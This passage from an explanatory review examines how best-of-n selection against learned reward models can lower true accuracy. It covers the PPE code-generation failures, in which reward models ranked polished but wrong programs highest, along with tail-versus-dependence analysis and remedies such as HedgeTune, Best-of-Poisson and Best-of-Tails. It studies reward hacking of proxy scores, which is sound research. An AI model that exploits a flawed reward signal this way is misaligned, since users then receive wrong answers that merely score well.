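The failure also began among ordinary scores. The exact best n was 3, which places the turn in the calibration curve near the 75th percentile. With the question included, the estimated turn was near the 99th percentile. In the failing case, the top 1% of answers were shorter than the rest, contained fewer equations and were less likely to state a final answer in the expected form. These differences rule out a simple preference for long answers, but they don't establish what the reward model responded to.

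### Failures in code generation

The second set of tests covered more reward models but fewer answers per question. It used PPE, a public collection by Frick and colleagues (2024) in which one of four language models generated 32 answers to each question. The five tasks were competition mathematics, advanced science questions, multiple-choice questions from many subjects, instructions with checkable requirements, and short Python programming problems from the MBPP+ benchmark. Thirteen learned reward models, all from 2024 or earlier, scored the answers, giving 65 pairings of task and reward model.

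For each pairing, Gui and colleagues compared the correctness of the four highest-scoring answers with the average for all 32. The top four were worse than average in only six pairings, all in code generation.

| Reward model on MBPP+ | Rank accuracy | Top four minus average | Best n | Loss from best n to 32 | Held-out gain from limiting n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 54% | −1.4 points | 2 | 5.9 points | 5.9 points |
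| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51% | −2.8 points | 2 | 4.3 points | 3.9 points |
| Starling-7B | 39% | −15.7 points | 1 | 16.5 points | 16.5 points |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46% | −3.9 points | 1 | 4.5 points | 4.5 points |
| InternLM2-7B | 45% | −11.4 points | 1 | 17.1 points | 17.1 points |
| Nemotron-340B | 48% | −6.8 points | 1 | 7.6 points | 7.6 points |

Only Eurus showed a statistically clear rise followed by a decline. For the last four models in the table, the best n was 1, so a program picked at random was more likely to be correct than the highest-scoring program from any larger sample. These four included the largest reward model, which has 340 billion parameters.

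Wrong programs that scored near the top looked more polished than other wrong programs. They were typically about 13% longer and more often had valid syntax, a description of the function and explanatory text around the code. They were about 13 percentage points less likely to contain examples or built-in checks. These are only associations, but they are consistent with the model giving higher scores to professional-looking code.

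The failures also depended on which language model wrote the programs. With programs by Llama 3 8B, Eurus's top four were 13.0 points better than average, but with programs by Claude 3 Haiku they were 12.7 points worse. The other five reward models in the table also did better than average with some language models and worse with others. A number of candidates that is safe for one pairing of language model and reward model may therefore be harmful for another.

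### Heavy-tailed error or a preference for bad answers

A decline can have two causes. Heavy-tailed errors that are independent of true value can at worst reduce the winner to the level of a random draw. A scoring model that systematically gives bad answers higher scores can make the winner worse than a random draw, even if its errors have light tails.

Errors that are independent of true value can't make the top-scoring group worse than average, except by chance, whatever the shape of their tail. This also holds if the errors are independent only after an increasing transformation of the scores, because such a transformation keeps the scores in the same order and so leaves the top group unchanged.

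This test rules out independent errors as the explanation for Tulu's clear decline on MATH, where the answers it scored in the top 1% were 3.1 points worse than average (95% interval 1.3 to 4.8). The same reasoning applies to Starling, InternLM2-7B and Nemotron on code, where a randomly chosen program clearly beat the highest-scored of 32. Starling ranked the wrong program above the right one in 61% of pairs, so its failure was not confined to the highest scores.

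The evidence for Eurus is less certain. Its top four programs were slightly worse than average, and its top eight were 0.3 points better. Eurus has a rank accuracy of 54%, so choosing the better-scoring of two programs improves on a random choice by at most about 2 points, assuming similar accuracy across problems. A subsequent loss of 5.9 points would leave the best of 32 about 4 points below a random choice. That suggests a preference for wrong programs, but the loss could be as small as 1.8 points, so independent errors remain possible.

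Evidence of dependence doesn't show that the errors have a light tail. Wrong answers' scores might have a heavier tail than right answers' scores, a wider spread with the same shape, or a higher average, and any of these can put too many wrong answers at the top. Gui and colleagues suggest plotting the logarithm of the share of wrong answers that score above each level. Every wrong answer has a true value of 0, so its score is entirely error. At high scores, an exponential tail gives a straight line, a normal tail gives a line that bends downwards, and a heavy tail gives one that gradually flattens out. They did not use these plots to classify the tails in PPE, where each question has only 32 answers.

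The cause of a decline is harder to identify when the winner is still better than a random answer. Heavy-tailed independent errors produce such a decline, but so does a bias toward bad answers that has not yet outweighed the scorer's useful information. Larger pools may help distinguish the two causes by showing whether the winner eventually becomes worse than the average answer.

Most pairings showed no decline, and that doesn't rule out heavy tails either. In the earlier calculations for right-or-wrong answers, Student t errors with five degrees of freedom gave the best result at 22 to 24 candidates, so a pool of 32 would show hardly any loss.

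In 2024, Kwa and colleagues' measurements suggested light tails, which should let selection keep increasing true value if errors are independent of it. Yet Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*, had found that strong optimization of small reward models eventually reduced true value. Kwa and colleagues thought the likely explanation was dependence between error and true value. They also allowed that a better search might find heavy tails in open reward models, or that OpenAI's reward models might have heavier-tailed errors than the open ones. The failures on MATH and MBPP+ show that dependence occurs and is enough to cause a decline, although they involve different reward models from the 2023 experiments.

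### Predicting failures and limiting n

To test whether limiting n would help on new questions, Gui and colleagues split the questions for each pairing in half. If the top four answers in one half were worse than average, they chose the best n for that half and applied it to the other. Otherwise they kept n = 32. They then swapped the halves and repeated the procedure.

For the six failing pairings, this raised the share of correct answers by an average of 9.2 percentage points compared with always using n = 32. The gains for Eurus, Starling, InternLM2-7B and Nemotron remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of pairings tested. Much of the gain came from setting n to 1, which means ignoring the reward model. Across all 65 pairings, the average gain was only 0.85 points, because most had no failure to correct.

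The softer rule described earlier, which picks at random but favours high scores, performed about as well. It used the ranks of all 32 answers instead of their scores, and its strength was also set using the other half of the questions. It gained 9.2 points on the failing pairings and 0.68 points overall. The difference between the two rules across all pairings could be due to chance.

Gui and colleagues also asked which measurements could predict where a limit would help. They split each of the 65 pairings in half, and in nine of the 130 resulting cases, the limit chosen from one half produced a clear gain in the other. Eight of these were in code generation and one was in the science task. If we compare a random case in which the limit helped with one in which it didn't, the first looked riskier 98.3% of the time when judged by the correctness of the top four answers, and 97.2% of the time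 when judged by ordinary rank accuracy. With only nine positive cases, this difference could easily be due to chance.

This result weakens the practical case for a special measure of the top scores, at least in these data. The earlier simulations showed that rank accuracy can miss failures among the top scores, but the reward models that failed in PPE also ranked ordinary pairs poorly. The correctness of the top group is still useful for choosing n, because those are the answers that selection favours.

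The spread of the highest scores can be measured without knowing which answers are right. It identified the riskier case 35.5% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing, though the uncertainty range includes 50%. In these tests, the shape of the score distribution did not indicate whether the top-scoring answers included good ones.

### Choosing how strongly to select

Limiting n is one way to weaken selection. Khalaf and colleagues study selection strength more generally, and define the hacking threshold as the point beyond which stronger selection raises the proxy score but lowers true value. They distinguish four ways true value can change as selection strengthens: it can rise steadily, rise then fall, fall then rise, or fall steadily. Eurus showed the second pattern on code, while Starling showed the fourth, for which it is best not to select.

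With best-of-n, the step from one candidate to two is already large. It raises the winner's average rank from 0.50 to 0.67, where 1 is the top of the score distribution. Khalaf and colleagues propose a rule with finer steps, called Best-of-Poisson. It draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds 1, and uses the result as the number of candidates. The average rank of the winner is

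1 − 1/μ + (1 − e^(−μ))/μ².

With μ = 0.5, the rule draws only one candidate 61% of the time, and the winner's average rank is 0.57.

Best-of-Poisson is also close to the best possible trade-off between a high proxy score and a small divergence from the original answers. The exact optimum multiplies each answer's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score, but calculating those probabilities for a language model would require a sum over every possible text. If scores are expressed as ranks, Best-of-Poisson reaches the same average score as the optimum with at most 0.007 nats more divergence. It raises the proxy score efficiently but doesn't make the proxy more accurate.

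Their procedure, HedgeTune, finds the right strength from a sample of answers with known true values and proxy scores. It can set n for best-of-n, μ for Best-of-Poisson, or the strength of the softer rule for a fixed n. For best-of-n, it solves the equation given earlier for the peak of the winner's expected true value. HedgeTune works for either cause of decline because it estimates how true value changes with rank, without assuming anything about the tail of the errors. However, the labelled sample must resemble the answers in actual use. In PPE, the results depended on which model wrote the answers, which shows how easily a mismatch can change the result.

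### Best-of-Tails

Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, adjust the strength of selection separately for each question, without knowing which answers are right. They scale scores to lie between 0 and 1 and examine the gap g between each score and the maximum of 1. Near the maximum, they assume that

P(gap ≤ g) ≈ g^(1/κ).

More answers score close to the maximum when κ is larger. With κ = 2, 32% of answers are within 0.1 of the maximum, while with κ = 0.2 only one in 100,000 is.

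They estimate κ by applying the Hill estimator to the inverse of the gaps. If g₁, …, gₖ are the gaps of the k highest-scoring answers and gₖ₊₁ is the next gap, the estimate is

κ̂ = (1/k) · [ln(gₖ₊₁/g₁) + … + ln(gₖ₊₁/gₖ)].

In the tests, k is about √n, so it is 4 for 16 answers. If the four smallest gaps are 0.40, 0.42, 0.45 and 0.48, and the fifth is 0.50, the estimate is 0.14. If the best answer's gap were 0.001 instead of 0.40, the estimate would be 1.63.

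The estimate determines how strongly the rule favours high scores. An answer with score r receives the weight

[1 + (q − 1)·r/τ]^(1/(q − 1)), with q = 1 + κ̂/(κ̂ + κ₀),

and the rule picks an answer at random in proportion to these weights. The constant τ controls the overall strength, and κ₀ is usually the median estimate across questions. As q approaches 1, the weights become exponential and the rule resembles best-of-n when τ is small. At q = 2, the weights grow only linearly with the score. For τ = 0.01, which Hsu and colleagues use in one test, an answer that scores 0.9 is about 22,000 times as likely to win as one that scores 0.8 under exponential weights, but only 1.12 times as likely under linear weights. At q = 1.5, the value for a median question, the ratio is 1.26, so even there the rule is quite cautious.

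The choice of weights comes from an upper bound on how much true value a rule loses compared with the best possible rule. The bound falls as the rule raises the average proxy score, but it includes a penalty for uneven weights that is proportional to the scorer's typical error. Hsu and colleagues argue that this penalty is the main danger when many answers score near the maximum. In their approximation, it then grows without limit under exponential weights as τ shrinks, but stays bounded under linear weights. When few answers score that high, the penalty is mild under both, and exponential weights raise the average score more.

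They call a large κ a heavy tail, but this is different from a heavy-tailed error in Theorem 5. A large κ means that many answers score near the maximum, rather than a few scoring far above the rest. A single extreme error can still change the estimate, κ̂. In the example with 16 answers, one greatly overrated answer would raise κ̂ from 0.14 to 1.63 and make the rule more cautious. An excellent answer that deserved the same high score would have the same effect.

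The experiments used three small language models, four reward models with between 1.4 and 8 billion parameters, and questions from GSM8K, MATH and the mathematics and chemistry parts of MMLU. For each question, Hsu and colleagues generated 4,096 answers and drew smaller sets of n answers, with n up to 1,024. As n grew, the accuracy of best-of-n often peaked and then declined, while the cautious rule with linear weights stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails generally avoided the decline and reached higher accuracy than the cautious rule, but its advantage varied. It beat all the alternatives for one combination on MATH, matched best-of-n for one on MMLU, and came close to the cautious rule for one on GSM8K.

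A similar pattern appeared on AlpacaFarm, a collection of open-ended requests. The "true" values there came from another reward model, so an error shared by both models would have gone unnoticed.

Hsu and colleagues found declines more often than Gui and colleagues, who found none on GSM8K or MATH when the reward model saw the question. Hsu and colleagues used up to 1,024 candidates instead of 256, different language models, and mostly older reward models. Gui and colleagues also counted a decline only if it was statistically clear. The two sets of results are therefore compatible, but we can't tell from them which of these differences matters most.

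Best-of-Tails gives unreliable estimates with fewer than about 50 candidates, and its estimates can be misleading when the scores form several clusters. Because κ₀ is the median estimate, the method treats about half of all questions as needing more than medium caution, even if the scorer is accurate on every one. Gui and colleagues could not compare Best-of-Tails with their limit on n, because the reward scores in PPE have no known maximum from which to measure the gaps.
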